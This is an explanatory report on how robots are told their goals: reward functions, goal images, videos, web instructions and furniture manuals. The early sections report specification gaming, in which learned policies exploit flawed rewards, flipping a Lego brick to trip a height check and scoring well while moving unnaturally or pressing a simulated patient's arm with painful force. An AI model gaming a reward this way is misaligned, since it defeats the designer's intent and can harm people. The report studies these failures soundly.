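# Telling robots what to achieve through videos, sketches and web instructions instead of reward functions

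## Reward functions and other ways to state a goal

Goal specification is the part of robotics concerned with telling a robot what to achieve. An engineer can program a factory arm by writing out every movement in advance, without ever stating the goal. A robot that learns its own movements needs a separate statement of the goal to determine which of its attempts were good. The standard way to state the goal is a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each state or action. Training then pushes the robot toward behaviour that collects the largest total. Researchers have also tried having the robot take its goal from something people already make for each other, such as a page of instructions, a video of someone doing the job or a drawing of the result. This report calls such a text, video or drawing the robot's source.

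Videos are an appealing way to state a goal because most people can film themselves loading a dishwasher, while very few can write a formula that defines a loaded one. Whether the robot interprets the video correctly depends a good deal on how closely the video resembles the robot's own kitchen and body.

### States, actions and rewards

Reward functions come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. It treats a task as a series of time steps. At each step the world is in some state s, which for a robot arm might be the angles of its joints and the positions of the objects in front of it. The robot takes an action, such as a set of joint speeds, and the world moves to a new state. A policy, written π, is the rule or network that picks the next action from what the robot observes. The reward function R(s) attaches a number to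 each state. Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, give the usual objective, which is to find the policy that maximises

E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

E is the average over everything left to chance, including the starting state and how the world responds to each action. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now. The calculation includes nothing else about the task, so training does nothing to protect things the designer cares about but leaves out of R.

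### The brick that turned over

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, wanted a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm had six joints and a three-fingered gripper, and each attempt lasted 7.5 seconds, divided into 150 steps. The obvious reward function gives 1 when one brick sits on the other and 0 otherwise. It states the goal well, but the arm learned nothing from it, because an arm that starts by moving more or less at random almost never stacks two bricks and so almost never receives a reward.

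The team therefore added smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. In the published version, the arm receives 0.125 for bringing its fingers to the first brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for completing the stack. Grasping also needed a formula, so the team counted the brick as grasped once it was at least 3 cm above the table, reasoning that only a held brick gets that high. While still designing the rewards, they measured this height from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm learned to flip the brick over.

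Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain in *Specification gaming* that the reward depended on the height of the brick's underside, and turning the brick over puts the underside on top. Their account originally made it sound as if the reward grew with height. A reader on the forum LessWrong asked why the arm did not place the brick upside down on the other one and collect even more. The reply, posted under the forum copy, was that the arm received a fixed amount for any height above 3 cm, so flipping was the easiest way to get it. Krakovna and colleagues note that a fuller formula would also require the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick, though both conditions are obvious once someone has seen the flip.

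Popov and colleagues also list a failure in which the arm picked up the brick but did not stack it, because letting go would end the reward for grasping before the reward for stacking began. In the version that rewards only grasping and stacking, holding the brick for an entire attempt yields at most 37.5 (150 steps at 0.25), whereas the policies that stack reliably average more than 100. The learner got stuck on the worse outcome even though the reward function ranked the two correctly. A designer therefore has to make sure that the reward function favours the right outcome and that a learner can find its way there.

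With enough care, the approach works. The finished policies stacked the bricks from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions. They used exact brick positions from the simulator, which would have required extra instruments to measure on a physical arm.

### Reward code written by language models

Language models can now do much of the work of writing reward functions. The model reads a description of the task, and often the simulator's source code, and writes several candidate reward functions in Python. A policy trains under each candidate, and the model revises the best ones based on the results. Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, report that the resulting rewards typically far surpass human-written ones.

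The method takes a lot of computation, since judging a reward function usually means training a robot with it. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to 80 candidate reward functions per task on its easier set of simulated tasks and up to 512 on the harder one. *InterEvolve* (Xu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) avoids the retraining by using a humanoid controller that accepts a new reward function directly. When asked to rotate a box in place, the robot failed under a human-designed reward, but under the reward program that the language model evolved, it walked around the box while pulling it. The evolved programs averaged 86.5% success over eight families of tasks, against 18.0% for a calibrated human-written reward, according to the survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026).

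The problem of stating the goal remains. Someone still has to define success, if only to choose between candidates, and that definition can be wrong in the same way a reward function can. Bhamidipaty and colleagues examined 67 policies meant to make simulated humanoids walk or crawl. Nine scored above 75% on the benchmark's own reward, and both human raters judged all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, both from the research team, but the team also wrote simple scripts that hopped backward or rocked on the spot and scored about as well. In another simulated task, a policy that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

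Coding agents have already written reward functions for physical robots. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) had agents write programs that check whether a pin is in its hole or a zip tie is fastened. People supplied a few minutes of recorded successes and failures, along with targets for accuracy and speed.

### Goals, demonstrations and plans

A reward function normally covers one task. A goal-conditioned policy chooses actions based on a description of the goal as well as the observation, so one network can do many tasks. The goal can be a list of target coordinates, which only specialists can read, or a picture of the finished scene. Cui and colleagues point out that to photograph the finished scene in the robot's own surroundings, a person usually has to do the task first, which leaves little for the robot to do. They suggest looser goals such as a picture from the internet,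 a hand sketch or a phrase like "open the microwave".

Looser goals raise the problem of grounding, which means linking a word, a drawn line or a video frame to objects, places and motions in the robot's surroundings. To act on "open the microwave", the robot has to find the microwave in its camera image and tell an open one from a closed one, and it can't learn to do either from the phrase alone.

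Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce demonstrated behaviour, without a reward function. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, each demonstration is a list of observations paired with the actions the demonstrator took, and a network learns to predict the action from the observation. *Robotic Task Generalization via Hindsight Trajectory Sketches* (Gu, Kirmani and colleagues, 2023) uses about 73,000 demonstrations of 542 tasks, all collected by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely. Teleoperation is slow, but it records the robot's own actions, which a video of a person doing the task does not contain. Behaviour cloning also copies the demonstrators' mistakes and has no means of improving on their performance.

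A robot can also get a plan from text. Li and colleagues describe SayCan, a 2022 system in which a language model scores short descriptions of skills the robot already has. The system weights each score by an estimate of whether the skill can succeed from the current state, and the robot carries out the skill with the highest result. The text determines the order of the steps, while the movements come from the previously trained skills. Vision-language-action models, a newer kind of network, turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot actions without an explicit plan.

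### One errand in five forms

A goal statement is under-specified when it leaves open something the user cares about, and over-specified when it fixes details the user does not care about. The same statement can easily be both.

A reward function for "put the cup on the table" might be R(s) = 1 if the cup's lowest point is within 1 cm of the tabletop's height and its centre lies inside the table's edges, and 0 otherwise. A cup lying on its side in spilled coffee satisfies this formula, and so does a cup that the gripper never releases. The formula also specifies details that the instruction leaves open. The 1 cm tolerance is arbitrary, and if the designer entered the edges as coordinates, the rewarded location doesn't change when someone moves the table.

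An instruction such as "put the cup on the table" includes almost no unnecessary detail, but it leaves much open, including which cup to move, where to put it and which way up. Gu and colleagues therefore describe language instructions as under-specifying the end state. A human listener fills these gaps without noticing them, but robots and the people who test them do this less well. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of failed robot episodes in which about a quarter involved a success condition missing from the instruction or a check that contradicted it.

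A photograph of the cup on the table specifies what the sentence leaves open, and more. It fixes the exact spot, the angle of the handle, the newspaper next to the cup and the light from the window. Gu and colleagues call a goal image over-specified on the end state, because it defines an entire configuration, much of which may be irrelevant. But the image doesn't specify how the cup should get there, so a robot that carries it upside down across the carpet can still match the photograph.

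With a drawing, the person chooses what to include. A sketch with three lines for a table and a small cylinder for the cup near its left edge leaves out the newspaper and the light, which is an advantage over a photograph. It also leaves out the cup's colour and true size, and the robot cannot tell whether the person wanted the cup near the left edge or just happened to draw it there. If the person instead draws the cup's path across a camera image, the line roughly fixes the route, but because the line is flat, the height of the hand remains ambiguous.

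A video specifies the most detail. It shows the whole motion, including the detour around a chair that may not be in the robot's room and the moment when the person changed hands. Gu and colleagues describe this as over-specification of the entire trajectory. But a video also leaves out important information. It barely shows how hard the fingers squeezed, and the images alone do not show whether the user just wanted the cup on the table or wanted it moved in exactly that way.

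### The correspondence problem

Videos raise a further difficulty because the body they show is usually human. An agent's embodiment is the body it acts with, including its limbs, grippers, sensors and reach. The part that touches things, whether a hand or a gripper, is the end effector, and on many robot arms it is a two-fingered gripper. It is not obvious which movement of such a gripper counts as the same as a person hooking two fingers through a cup's handle.

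The computer scientists Chrystopher Nehaniv and Kerstin Dautenhahn treated this as a general question about animals and machines in a book chapter, *The Correspondence Problem* (2002). In *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*, they describe an imitator that observes a behaviour leading a demonstrator through a series of subgoals. The imitator must then find and carry out actions that lead from a corresponding start through corresponding subgoals, using its own body, which may be quite different from the demonstrator's.

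The most important word here is "corresponding", which has no single meaning even between two people. If the demonstrator facing you raises her left arm, you can raise your left arm or mirror her with your right. If she picks up a brush, you can pick up the same brush or another of the same type. Dolphins that imitate human trainers raise their tails when a trainer raises a leg.

Their formal version uses a set Φ of pairs of states, one state for each agent, that count as the same, and a set Ψ of pairs of action sequences that count as the same. If both agents start in paired states and carry out paired action sequences, they must end in paired states. Suppose that Ψ pairs "hook two fingers through the handle and lift" with "pinch the rim and lift", and Φ pairs states in which the cup is at the same height. If the cup slips out of the gripper, this condition fails and the two actions did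 not correspond, even if they looked similar on film.

Many correspondences can satisfy the condition, so Nehaniv and Dautenhahn choose among them with an error measure, which adds up the mismatch in states, actions or both over k stages of the behaviour. With k = 1 and only states counted, only the cup's final position matters, so pinching the rim is as good as hooking the handle. With a large k and actions counted, the robot has to follow the person's movements closely, including the detour. The video doesn't specify which measure to use, so the designer chooses it or the training data determine it by default.

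Any system that takes its goal from a source therefore faces the same questions, here with the film of the cup as the example:

- What does the source contain? The film shows a hand, a cup and a route, with no forces and no robot actions.
- What must the robot add? It has to find its own cup and table, and work out a grip that its own gripper can manage.
- What must be alike between the source and the robot's situation for the reading to be right? This is the match assumption. Here the robot's cup must allow some grip that does the work of the person's, and the table must be within the arm's reach.
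- What happens when the match fails? The gripper may close on air, which anyone can see. Or the robot may set the wrong cup neatly on the table and register a success.

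## Web instructions translated into a household robot's plan

A how-to page lists the steps of a job in ordinary sentences, in an order that works for people. In *Understanding and Executing Instructions for Everyday Manipulation Tasks* (2010), Tenorth, Nyga and Beetz of the Technical University of Munich tried to turn such pages into programs for a household robot. As far as they knew, nobody had done this before. At the time, wikihow.com had about 45,000 sets of instructions and ehow.com had more than 250,000.

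The usual way to plan a new task was to give a program a goal and a list of basic actions, and let it search for a sequence of actions that reached the goal. A kitchen has so many objects, and so many ways of handling each, that this search became infeasible. Copying the sequence from a web page avoided the search. The team expected the first translation to be "almost working but buggy", and planned to have other programs find and repair the mistakes. They considered only tasks that consist of picking up, putting down and handling objects. They also took text only from the two websites, so that the robot would not treat other writing, such as a short story, as instructions.

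### "Place the cup on the table"

The Stanford parser, a program that works out the structure of a sentence, first divided "Place the cup on the table" into a verb, a noun phrase ("the cup") and a prepositional phrase ("on the table"). The result was a parse tree, which branches from the whole sentence down to single words. A set of rules then worked back up the tree, making "table" an object, joining it with "on" to make a place, making "cup" a second object, and combining all of this with the verb into one instruction.

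Because these units could contain each other, the rules could also handle "to the left of the top left corner of the place mat". The program handled pronouns more crudely, assuming that "it" always meant the last object mentioned. This usually worked, but the program would have interpreted "put the cup on the table and fill it" as an instruction to fill the table.

The next step was to work out what the words meant. WordNet, a database of English, groups words into sets of synonyms, one for each meaning, so a word with several meanings belongs to several sets. Many of these sets are linked to Cyc, a very large collection of concepts that researchers wrote by hand in a form of logic. For the noun "cup", the links led to two candidates, DrinkingMug and Cup-UnitOfVolume (the measure used for flour).

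The program chose the meanings of the verb and the object together. If A is a possible concept for the verb, O a possible concept for the object and p the prepositions in the sentence, it picked the pair that maximised

P(O, A | p) = P(O | A) · P(A | p)

The factor P(A | p) uses the preposition to determine the verb's meaning, since "taking something from" usually means picking it up and "taking something to" means putting it somewhere. The factor P(O | A) measures how often that kind of object occurs with that kind of action. The formula assumes that once the verb's meaning is known, the preposition gives no further information about the object.

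Suppose that "place" with "on" means PuttingSomethingSomewhere with probability 0.8, and that mugs make up 9% of the objects in such actions while units of volume make up 1%. The mug then scores 0.09 × 0.8 = 0.072 and the unit of volume scores 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008, so the program chooses the mug. The real probabilities came from the training instructions. If the instructions contained no evidence about a word, the program used the word's most common meaning in WordNet.

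It then wrote the instruction as a set of logical statements, which in plain English are:

- put1 is a case of putting something somewhere.
- cup1 is a drinking mug.
- table1 is a table, in the sense of a piece of furniture.
- put1 acts on cup1.
- The purpose of put1 is that cup1 is on table1.

The last statement is a postcondition, something that should be true once the action is over. The robot's knowledge base also listed the details each kind of action requires. Putting something somewhere requires an object and a place, so the program could detect when a page included only one of them.

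Finally, the program translated the statements into the robot's own plan language, where the whole sentence came down to one command:

achieve (loc drinkingmug1 location1)

Here drinkingmug1 stands for "an entity of type cup" and location1 for "a location on table1". The robot was to identify the specific cup and spot only when it ran the plan. It would look for matching objects in its knowledge base, which linked each object to a visual model for finding it with the camera and to a routine for grasping it. The translation produced only this command, and people had already written the plans for moving an object to a place.

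The sentence had now become a goal, but it was still as under-specified as the original instruction.

### How much of a page came through

Tenorth and colleagues tested the translation on 88 training instructions and 64 test instructions, each a single step from a web page. They checked by hand whether the formal version contained all the relevant information from each sentence.

Their abstract reports that the system correctly transformed up to 80% of the instructions. That figure is for the training set (70 of 88), with handmade parse trees and 72 missing links between WordNet and Cyc that the team had added for that set. With automatic parsing, the training figure was 65%. On the test set, for which the team added no links, the system imported 36 of 64 instructions (56%) with handmade trees and 31 (48%) with automatic parsing. The 48% is the best guide to how the system would have done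 on a new page without help.

In the fully automatic test, 20 of the 33 failures happened before the program began working out what words meant. The parser caused 14 of those 20, and it did worse as sentences got longer. The system also could not handle steps that weren't phrased as commands. With hand-made parse trees, 28 failures remained, 20 of them from missing links between WordNet and Cyc. For example, the robot couldn't use even a simple sentence about a saucepan if nobody had linked the word "saucepan" to a concept.

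The results also varied a great deal between pages:

| Test page | Grammar recognised | Imported | Imported after adding eight links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Making a pancake | 93% | 73% | 81% |
| Making iced coffee | 88% | 63% | 88% |
| Washing dishes | 92% | 46% | 62% |
| Boiling an egg | 78% | 33% | 57% |

These figures must come from the hand-made trees, since all five pages scored above 69%, the share of test instructions that the system recognised with automatic parsing. The eight added links were for common words, so they would have helped with many other pages too, but someone had to notice they were missing and add them. Language models have since replaced this kind of parser.

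No robot carried out any of these plans. Tenorth and colleagues say this was because the plans still lacked information the robot would have to infer, and because the robot was not yet good enough at handling objects. The percentages therefore measure only how well the system translated sentences.

### Filling in what the page left out

A map of the kitchen was meant to supply some of the missing information. The team had scanned the room with a laser, and a program had identified the furniture and entered it in the knowledge base. The system could then match the word "table" to a particular table, 0.74 m high and at a known position.

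Records of earlier actions were meant to supply more of what the instructions left out. One table-setting page includes the instruction to put things "in front of the chair" but omits that they go on the table, so a robot that took this literally could put the place mat on the floor. From logs of where objects had previously ended up, the system learned rules of the form "if x is between 0.6 and 1.8, y is between 2.32 and 2.98 and the object is tableware, then it goes on table1". The logs could come from any activity that involved putting objects on tables, not just table-setting. However, the rule contains the coordinates of one room, so it would be wrong if someone moved the table.

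A simulator was meant to catch the remaining mistakes. In *Towards Performing Everyday Manipulation Activities*, Beetz, Jain and colleagues (2010) described this stage for a seven-step wikiHow page on setting a table. On the first simulated run, the robot drove into the chair while trying to put down the place mat. A repair rule added a step to move the chair, but the robot now had the place mat in its grippers and could not grip the chair. Another repair had it put the mat down first. By default the robot returned the chair after placing each object, so the same two problems recurred for the napkin, the plate and everything else, until a later stage removed the repetition. By the end, a few lines of instructions had become more than 2,000 lines of program.

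One of the repairs seems to have undone something the web page's writer wanted. The simulator showed the plate landing on the napkin, and the debugging program treated this as a fault and moved the napkin to make room. But according to the page, the plate should just cover the napkin's right side.

Beetz and colleagues also report that automatic improvements made table setting 24% to 45% faster in simulation. They measured this on a plan written by people, so the result is only weak evidence of how much plans translated from web instructions would improve.

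Tenorth and colleagues also report that it remained hard to infer how many of each item a table needs, since each guest needs a plate but the whole table needs only one soup tureen. The companion article partly addresses this with a statistical model of who sat where at earlier meals and what they used. For a breakfast with Anna, Bert and Dorothy, the model gave a 91% chance that Anna would use a cup and a 3% chance that she would use a bowl. The robot was to set out anything above 5%. Without the names, the result was a cup, a knife, a plate, a spoon and a bowl for everyone. The model worked only for a household with data on earlier meals, and it included no general rule that a table needs only one tureen.

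### Two robots make a pancake

Soon afterwards, the Munich group got robots to carry out a plan from a web page. *Robotic Roommates Making Pancakes* (2011), by Beetz, Klank and colleagues, describes a public demonstration in which one robot fetched a bottle of pancake mix and a second one cooked. The demonstration had taken place by October 2010, when a reader commented on *Robots Make and Deliver Pancakes*, a post on the robotics website Hizook. In that post, the team explains that a robot that does not know what to do "downloads the required information from the Internet", which was true of part of the job.

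The wikiHow page has seven steps. The reader takes the mix from the refrigerator, adds 400 ml of milk and shakes the bottle, pours the mix into a frying pan, waits three minutes, flips the pancake, waits another three minutes and puts it on a plate. The generated plan has six:

1. Have the pancake mix in hand.
2. Have the contents of the container transferred to the frying pan.
3. Wait 180 seconds.
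4. Have the pancake flipped.
5. Wait 180 seconds.
6. Have the pancake on the plate.

The team left the milk step out of the program because the robot had no routine for pouring milk into a bottle, and they added the milk themselves.

Other websites helped the robot find the bottle. The system learned to recognise the label from a photograph on an online shop for German groceries, which also listed the product as perishable. It then used a general rule that perishable goods belong in a refrigerator to work out where to look, although the recipe had already mentioned the refrigerator.

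People supplied much of the information that the web instructions lacked. Tenorth, Klank and colleagues explain in *Web-enabled Robots* that the robot could match the words "pancake mix" to the right concept but had no information that such a liquid comes in a container, or that it had to find this container, open it and pour from it. They found no source for these relations, so they specified them by hand. The recipe also omits how high to hold the bottle and how long to pour. The robot estimated the bottle's weight from the strain on its joints and used the team's formula to convert that weight into a pouring time.

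The instruction "Flip the pancake around" took the most work. The team had fitted the spatula with a broader handle so that the cooking robot could hold it in its oversized hand. The robot picked up the spatula and used its cameras to measure how the spatula sat in its grip. It then lowered the tip until sensors in its fingers detected contact with the hot surface, which also gave the surface's height, and slid the spatula to the centre of the pancake. A person had taught the robot the lifting and turning motion by demonstration, and the program only adjusted this motion to the position of the pancake and the height of the pan. If the pancake stuck to the spatula, the robot moved its arm up and down until the pancake fell off.

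The recipe therefore supplied the order of the steps, the ingredients and the waiting times, while the movements came from routines people had prepared. SayCan divided the work similarly a decade later, with a language model in place of the recipe. Beetz and colleagues call their demonstration a feasibility study and acknowledge that they hand-coded some of the actions, but they don't report how often it worked.

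### Probabilistic Action Cores

Adding the missing knowledge by hand for every recipe would have defeated the purpose, so the group looked for a way to infer it. In *Everything Robots Always Wanted to Know about Housework* (2012), Nyga and Beetz first measured how much a robot would need to know. They ran the 2010 translation system over 8,786 wikiHow articles about food and entertaining and kept about 53,000 instructions after discarding remarks such as "Enjoy your meal". About 100 verbs covered almost all of these instructions, and the 15 most common verbs accounted for more than half.

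That made the task look manageable, because a programmer can write 100 routines. But the instructions omitted details the robot needed. "Add flour and mix well" doesn't specify what to add the flour to. "Push the spatula under the pancake" doesn't specify that the cook holds the spatula by its handle, or that only the blade goes under the pancake, between it and the pan.

Their solution, Probabilistic Action Cores, gives each verb a set of roles. Filling, for example, has a substance, a source and a destination. The system learns from labelled sentences which kinds of things tend to occupy the roles together, and then looks for

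arg max P(missing roles | given roles)

which is the most probable way to fill the empty roles given the occupied ones. For "flip the pancake", the tool is missing and the most probable one is a spatula.

The probabilities come from a Markov logic network, a set of logical rules with a weight attached to each. The network gives every complete interpretation x the probability

P(x) = (1/Z) · exp( Σᵢ wᵢ nᵢ(x) )

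where nᵢ(x) is the number of times rule i holds in x, wᵢ is the weight of that rule, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A rule can connect grammar with roles, which matters because people say both "fill a cup with water" and "fill milk into a bowl". The cup is the destination in the first sentence, but the word in the same grammatical position in the second is the substance. Other rules use WordNet's hierarchy of concepts. Milk and water are both liquids, and a bowl and a cup are both containers, so the system can learn that people fill containers with liquids and apply this to a glass of juice it has never read about.

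In the published test, Nyga and Beetz trained the model for "fill" on only three sentences and tried it on ten others with new objects. It gave every word in all ten the right meaning and role. They had some 1,400 labelled instructions available, but Markov logic takes so much computation that they used only a small part of WordNet and very few rules. The test covered only how the system interprets the words in a sentence. They illustrate the harder job of supplying what a sentence omits with an example in which the system inferred from "Fill the sink with water" that the water comes from the tap.

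A later version also inferred which action to perform. *Cloud-based Probabilistic Knowledge Services for Instruction Interpretation*, by Nyga and Beetz, uses the example of the laboratory instruction "neutralize 75ml of hydrochloric acid". The system inferred that neutralizing an acid requires a base, that the most likely base is sodium hydroxide, that the robot should add one to the other, and that it should use a pipette for such a small and exact amount. This is impressive for one short sentence, but the right amount of sodium hydroxide depends on the strength of both solutions, which the sentence doesn't mention and statistics about typical instructions can't supply.

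This version had 12 action cores for cooking and chemistry. Nyga and Beetz considered a large evaluation nearly impossible because the standard collections of labelled instructions do not record what the robot should end up doing. In *Interpretation of Natural-language Robot Instructions*, Nyga (2017) later filled gaps by analogy with thousands of other instruction sheets and ran the resulting plans in a simulator.

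The most probable answer can still be wrong for a particular kitchen or person, so Nyga, Roy and colleagues, in *Grounding Robot Plans from Natural Language Instructions with Incomplete World Knowledge* (2018), used their model's inferences to decide where the robot should look and what it should ask. If a plan needed milk and the robot could see none, the model identified the refrigerator as a likely place to search. If someone said "prepare breakfast" and the robot had no procedure for it, it asked what the person wanted. They tested the system on 19 tasks from wikiHow, pairing each task with several workspaces. Each workspace contained all the objects the task required and four that it did not.

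### The reader these pages were written for

All this work assumes that the robot resembles the reader the writer had in mind, someone with common sense, a normal kitchen and two hands. The Munich robots started with no equivalent of these, so the team gave them a laser map and a knowledge base to represent the kitchen, a library of grasping and pouring routines, and a spatula with a thicker handle.

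Tenorth, Klank and colleagues found common sense the hardest knowledge to supply. They point out that people learn most of it in early childhood and so rarely write it down. Some projects had tried to collect it by asking internet users to complete sentences, but the users mostly typed the same obvious statements and meant different things by them. A user might write that loading a dishwasher makes the dishes clean, which is true if someone also adds soap, closes the door and turns the machine on.

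When a word had no link to a concept, its sentence was missing from the plan, so the failure was at least visible. Tenorth, Nyga and Beetz were looking for ways to show a person how much of a page the robot had understood. A page that the system translates perfectly can be more dangerous, because the plan still leaves out whatever the writer took for granted, and some of the cooking instructions the group used never mention turning off the oven.

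## Manuals and tutorials used by robots and software agents

The Munich group wrote its translation rules by hand, but a program can also learn to follow instructions by trying them out. In 2009, S.R.K. Branavan and colleagues at MIT used reinforcement learning to train a program to carry out the instructions in Windows help pages. Software suits this approach because a program can open the wrong menu thousands of times without breaking anything.

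Later systems left most of the reading to large language models. In 2022, Wenlong Huang and colleagues had a language model write out the steps of household tasks, then replaced each step with the most similar action the agent could perform. SayCan, from the same year, similarly selected actions for a physical robot. Neither system looked up a page, because the language models had been trained on so many instructions that they could produce plausible steps for an ordinary chore.

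A model's memory is less helpful when a robot has to assemble a flat-pack chair that came out last month. Temiraliev, Yang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Robots via Retrieve-Reason-Act* that a model may recognise a pile of parts as a chair and still be unable to infer the order in which to assemble them. The robot needs the manual for that order.

### From a furniture manual to a robot's motions

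IKEA manuals consist almost entirely of drawings, so a robot that follows one needs a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. *Manual2Skill* (Tie, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to turn the drawings into a plan, a second network to work out where each part goes, and a path planner to move the robot's arms.

Software first numbers each loose part in a photograph. GPT-4o then compares this photograph with the picture of the finished product on the manual's cover and lists each part's name, number and role. In one chair, for example, part 2 is the seat frame, whose role is to support the person sitting on it. If two parts differ only in their numbers, the system treats them as interchangeable.

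GPT-4o then reads the pages and lists the parts that each step joins. Suppose a stool has side frames 0 and 1 and a seat 2, and the manual first joins frame 0 to the seat and then adds frame 1. The output is the nested list [[0, 2], 1], which the system reads from the inside out. This list is equivalent to an assembly graph, with single parts at the bottom, partly built pieces above them and the finished stool at the top. The robot must build each piece before using it in a larger one, but can otherwise work in any order.

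The graph doesn't specify where the frame should sit against the seat. For this, the second network receives the drawing of the step and a 3D scan of each piece, and predicts each piece's pose, meaning its position and orientation. These poses are relative to the imaginary camera from which the illustrator drew the page, so the system has to convert them into positions in the room. If the robot knows where piece A currently is, the conversion is

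C = (pose of A in the room) · (pose of A in the drawing)⁻¹

target pose of B in the room = C · (pose of B in the drawing)

The first line finds the transformation that maps the drawn A onto the real A, and the second applies the same transformation to B. Piece B therefore ends up beside A as in the drawing, wherever A is.

The robot then grasps the piece, holding sticks by the middle and using a fixture to present the edges of thin boards. It measures the piece's pose again after gripping it, and the planner searches for a collision-free path. At the end of the path, a person pushes the parts together. Insertion requires force sensing and constant correction, which Tie and colleagues left for future work.

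### What the success figures measure

Tie and colleagues tested the first stage on 102 IKEA items. GPT-4o produced a completely correct graph for 62% of the 50 items with six or fewer parts in the best of five runs, though the runs were fairly similar. It did much worse on the 52 items with seven or more parts, where a score that had reached 69.0% on the items with fewer parts was at most 13.4%.

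People also cropped each page to remove the nails, cartoon figures and speech bubbles, which distracted the model. With uncropped pages, accuracy fell by 25% on the stricter of the two measures.

In a simulator, the system assembled 29 of the 50 smaller items, compared with 15 for a method that worked from a picture of the finished product. The simulator moved the parts through the air without a robot. An assembly failed if a part ended up in the wrong place, collided with another part or hung unsupported.

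The physical tests used two robot arms and four IKEA products, with ten trials each. A person did the insertion. The figures below are the average share of steps completed. For the last column, the robot received the correct poses and only had to carry them out.

| Product | Poses estimated from the manual | Correct poses supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Flisat stool | 60% | 72.5% |
| Variera shelf | 80% | 85% |
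| Sundvik chair | 68% | 80% |
| Knagglig box | 85% | 90% |

Even with correct poses, the robot left 10% to 27.5% of the steps unfinished, mostly because the planner found no path around the obstacles or the robot had gripped the part badly. The drawings don't show robot arms, so a step that is easy for a person can leave no room for a gripper.

### Screws, dowels and part numbers

The first system did not account for the screws. In a follow-up, *Manual2Skill++*, Tie, Sun and colleagues (2025) labelled every hole and peg on every part and used a vision-language model to work out which ones each connector joins. For one chair, the model inferred from the first page of the manual that two wooden dowels connect the side frame to the backrest, and matched holes 1B and 1C with holes 5E and 5F.

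Once the system has these pairs, it can calculate the pose instead of guessing it from a drawing. It looks for the rotation R and shift t that minimise

Σᵢ ( |R xᵢᵃ + t − xᵢᵇ|² + α |R nᵢᵃ + nᵢᵇ|² )

where xᵢᵃ and xᵢᵇ are the positions of the two holes in pair i, and nᵢᵃ and nᵢᵇ are the directions they face. The first term is zero when the holes meet, and the second is zero when they face each other. The weight α sets how much the directions matter. This brought the errors down from centimetres to millimetres, but it requires an exact 3D model of every part. Tie and colleagues consider that realistic, since a manufacturer has such files and anyone else can scan the parts.

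The model identified every connection correctly in 42 of 85 assembly steps. When the team replaced one page of each manual with a blank, the model still got 35 steps right, so it was filling in some connections from its general knowledge of furniture.

In simulation, the robot made individual connections successfully 74% to 82% of the time, with the held piece starting about 2 cm above its target. But the chair requires 22 connections, with an average success rate of 76.7%. If failures are independent and the robot gets one try at each connection, it would finish the chair about 0.3% of the time.

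A model may also read correctly that a step takes four screws but choose the wrong type from the bag. Xi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CAPER*, had a small vision-language model describe the hardware in each step, then matched the description to the numbered parts listed in the manual. Their program also counts how many of each part the plan uses. If the count exceeds the number in the box, the program removes the least certain assignments until the plan fits.

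On 15 unseen pieces of furniture, CAPER never chose a part that was missing from the parts list. When Xi and colleagues ran the Manual2Skill procedure with the same small model in place of GPT-4o, it chose missing parts 118 times. But the inventory check is easy to satisfy, since a plan that uses no screws would pass it. When the program removes an assignment, it doesn't look for a replacement, so the repaired plan can be short of screws. Only 23% of CAPER's steps were entirely correct, counting the five products for which it produced no output as failures. Asking the same small model for a plan directly gave almost the same F1 score, a measure of accuracy that penalises both wrong and missing answers (40.9%, against 41.3% for CAPER).

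### How much the manual adds

A correct plan is weak evidence that a language model used the manual, because the model can often predict how a chair goes together without it. Temiraliev and colleagues tested this on the same 102 IKEA items by asking GPT-4o which parts connect to which and varying the documents they gave it.

The model had an F1 score of 0.446, where 1 is perfect, when given only the product's name, its category and a labelled picture of its parts. Adding the full manual raised the score to 0.537, and adding manuals for three similar products instead raised it to 0.513. The model got every connection right for 4 products without a manual, and for 9 with either the full manual or the manuals for similar products.

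On this test, most of the score came from general knowledge, and a manual for a different chair provided much of the benefit of the correct one. This is a serious weakness in a system that is supposed to take its goal from the manual. A robot that assembles a typical chair instead of the one in the manual will get most chairs nearly right but will make mistakes where the design is unusual, which is also where people need the manual.

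GPT-4o missed 711 of the 1,131 connections. In some cases the drawings hid a dowel inside the wood, and in others the model failed to track a part from one page to the next. GPT-4o was already old by 2026, so newer models may well read manuals better.

The same team also had a simulated robot fetch parts by following the manual. It completed a bench, a chair and a table, placed 8 of a desk's 12 parts and failed on a 21-part shelf. The parts were cubes with numbers painted on every side, so the experiment tested the order of the steps without requiring the robot to recognise or join anything.

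*JARVIS* (2026) describes a harder test in which a simulated arm builds LEGO models from pictures alone. Nine AI models wrote programs to control the arm and could look at the result after each attempt. The best overall score was 17.39, where 100 is a perfect assembly. Giving the AI models ready-made skills for grasping and placing bricks raised the average score from 7.88 to 14.71.

The number of bricks to add affected scores the most. When the starting structure was small, three of the stronger models averaged 40 on tasks with one or two bricks to add and 18 on tasks with three to five. Part of the difficulty was reading the instructions, since the best model identified only 25% of the required steps before the arm moved. Reflecting on a failed attempt didn't reliably help, and Gemini 3 Pro scored lower after doing so, even when the scoring ignored the extra time. The nine models included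 GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 but not the newest models of late 2026, so these scores are probably behind the state of the art.

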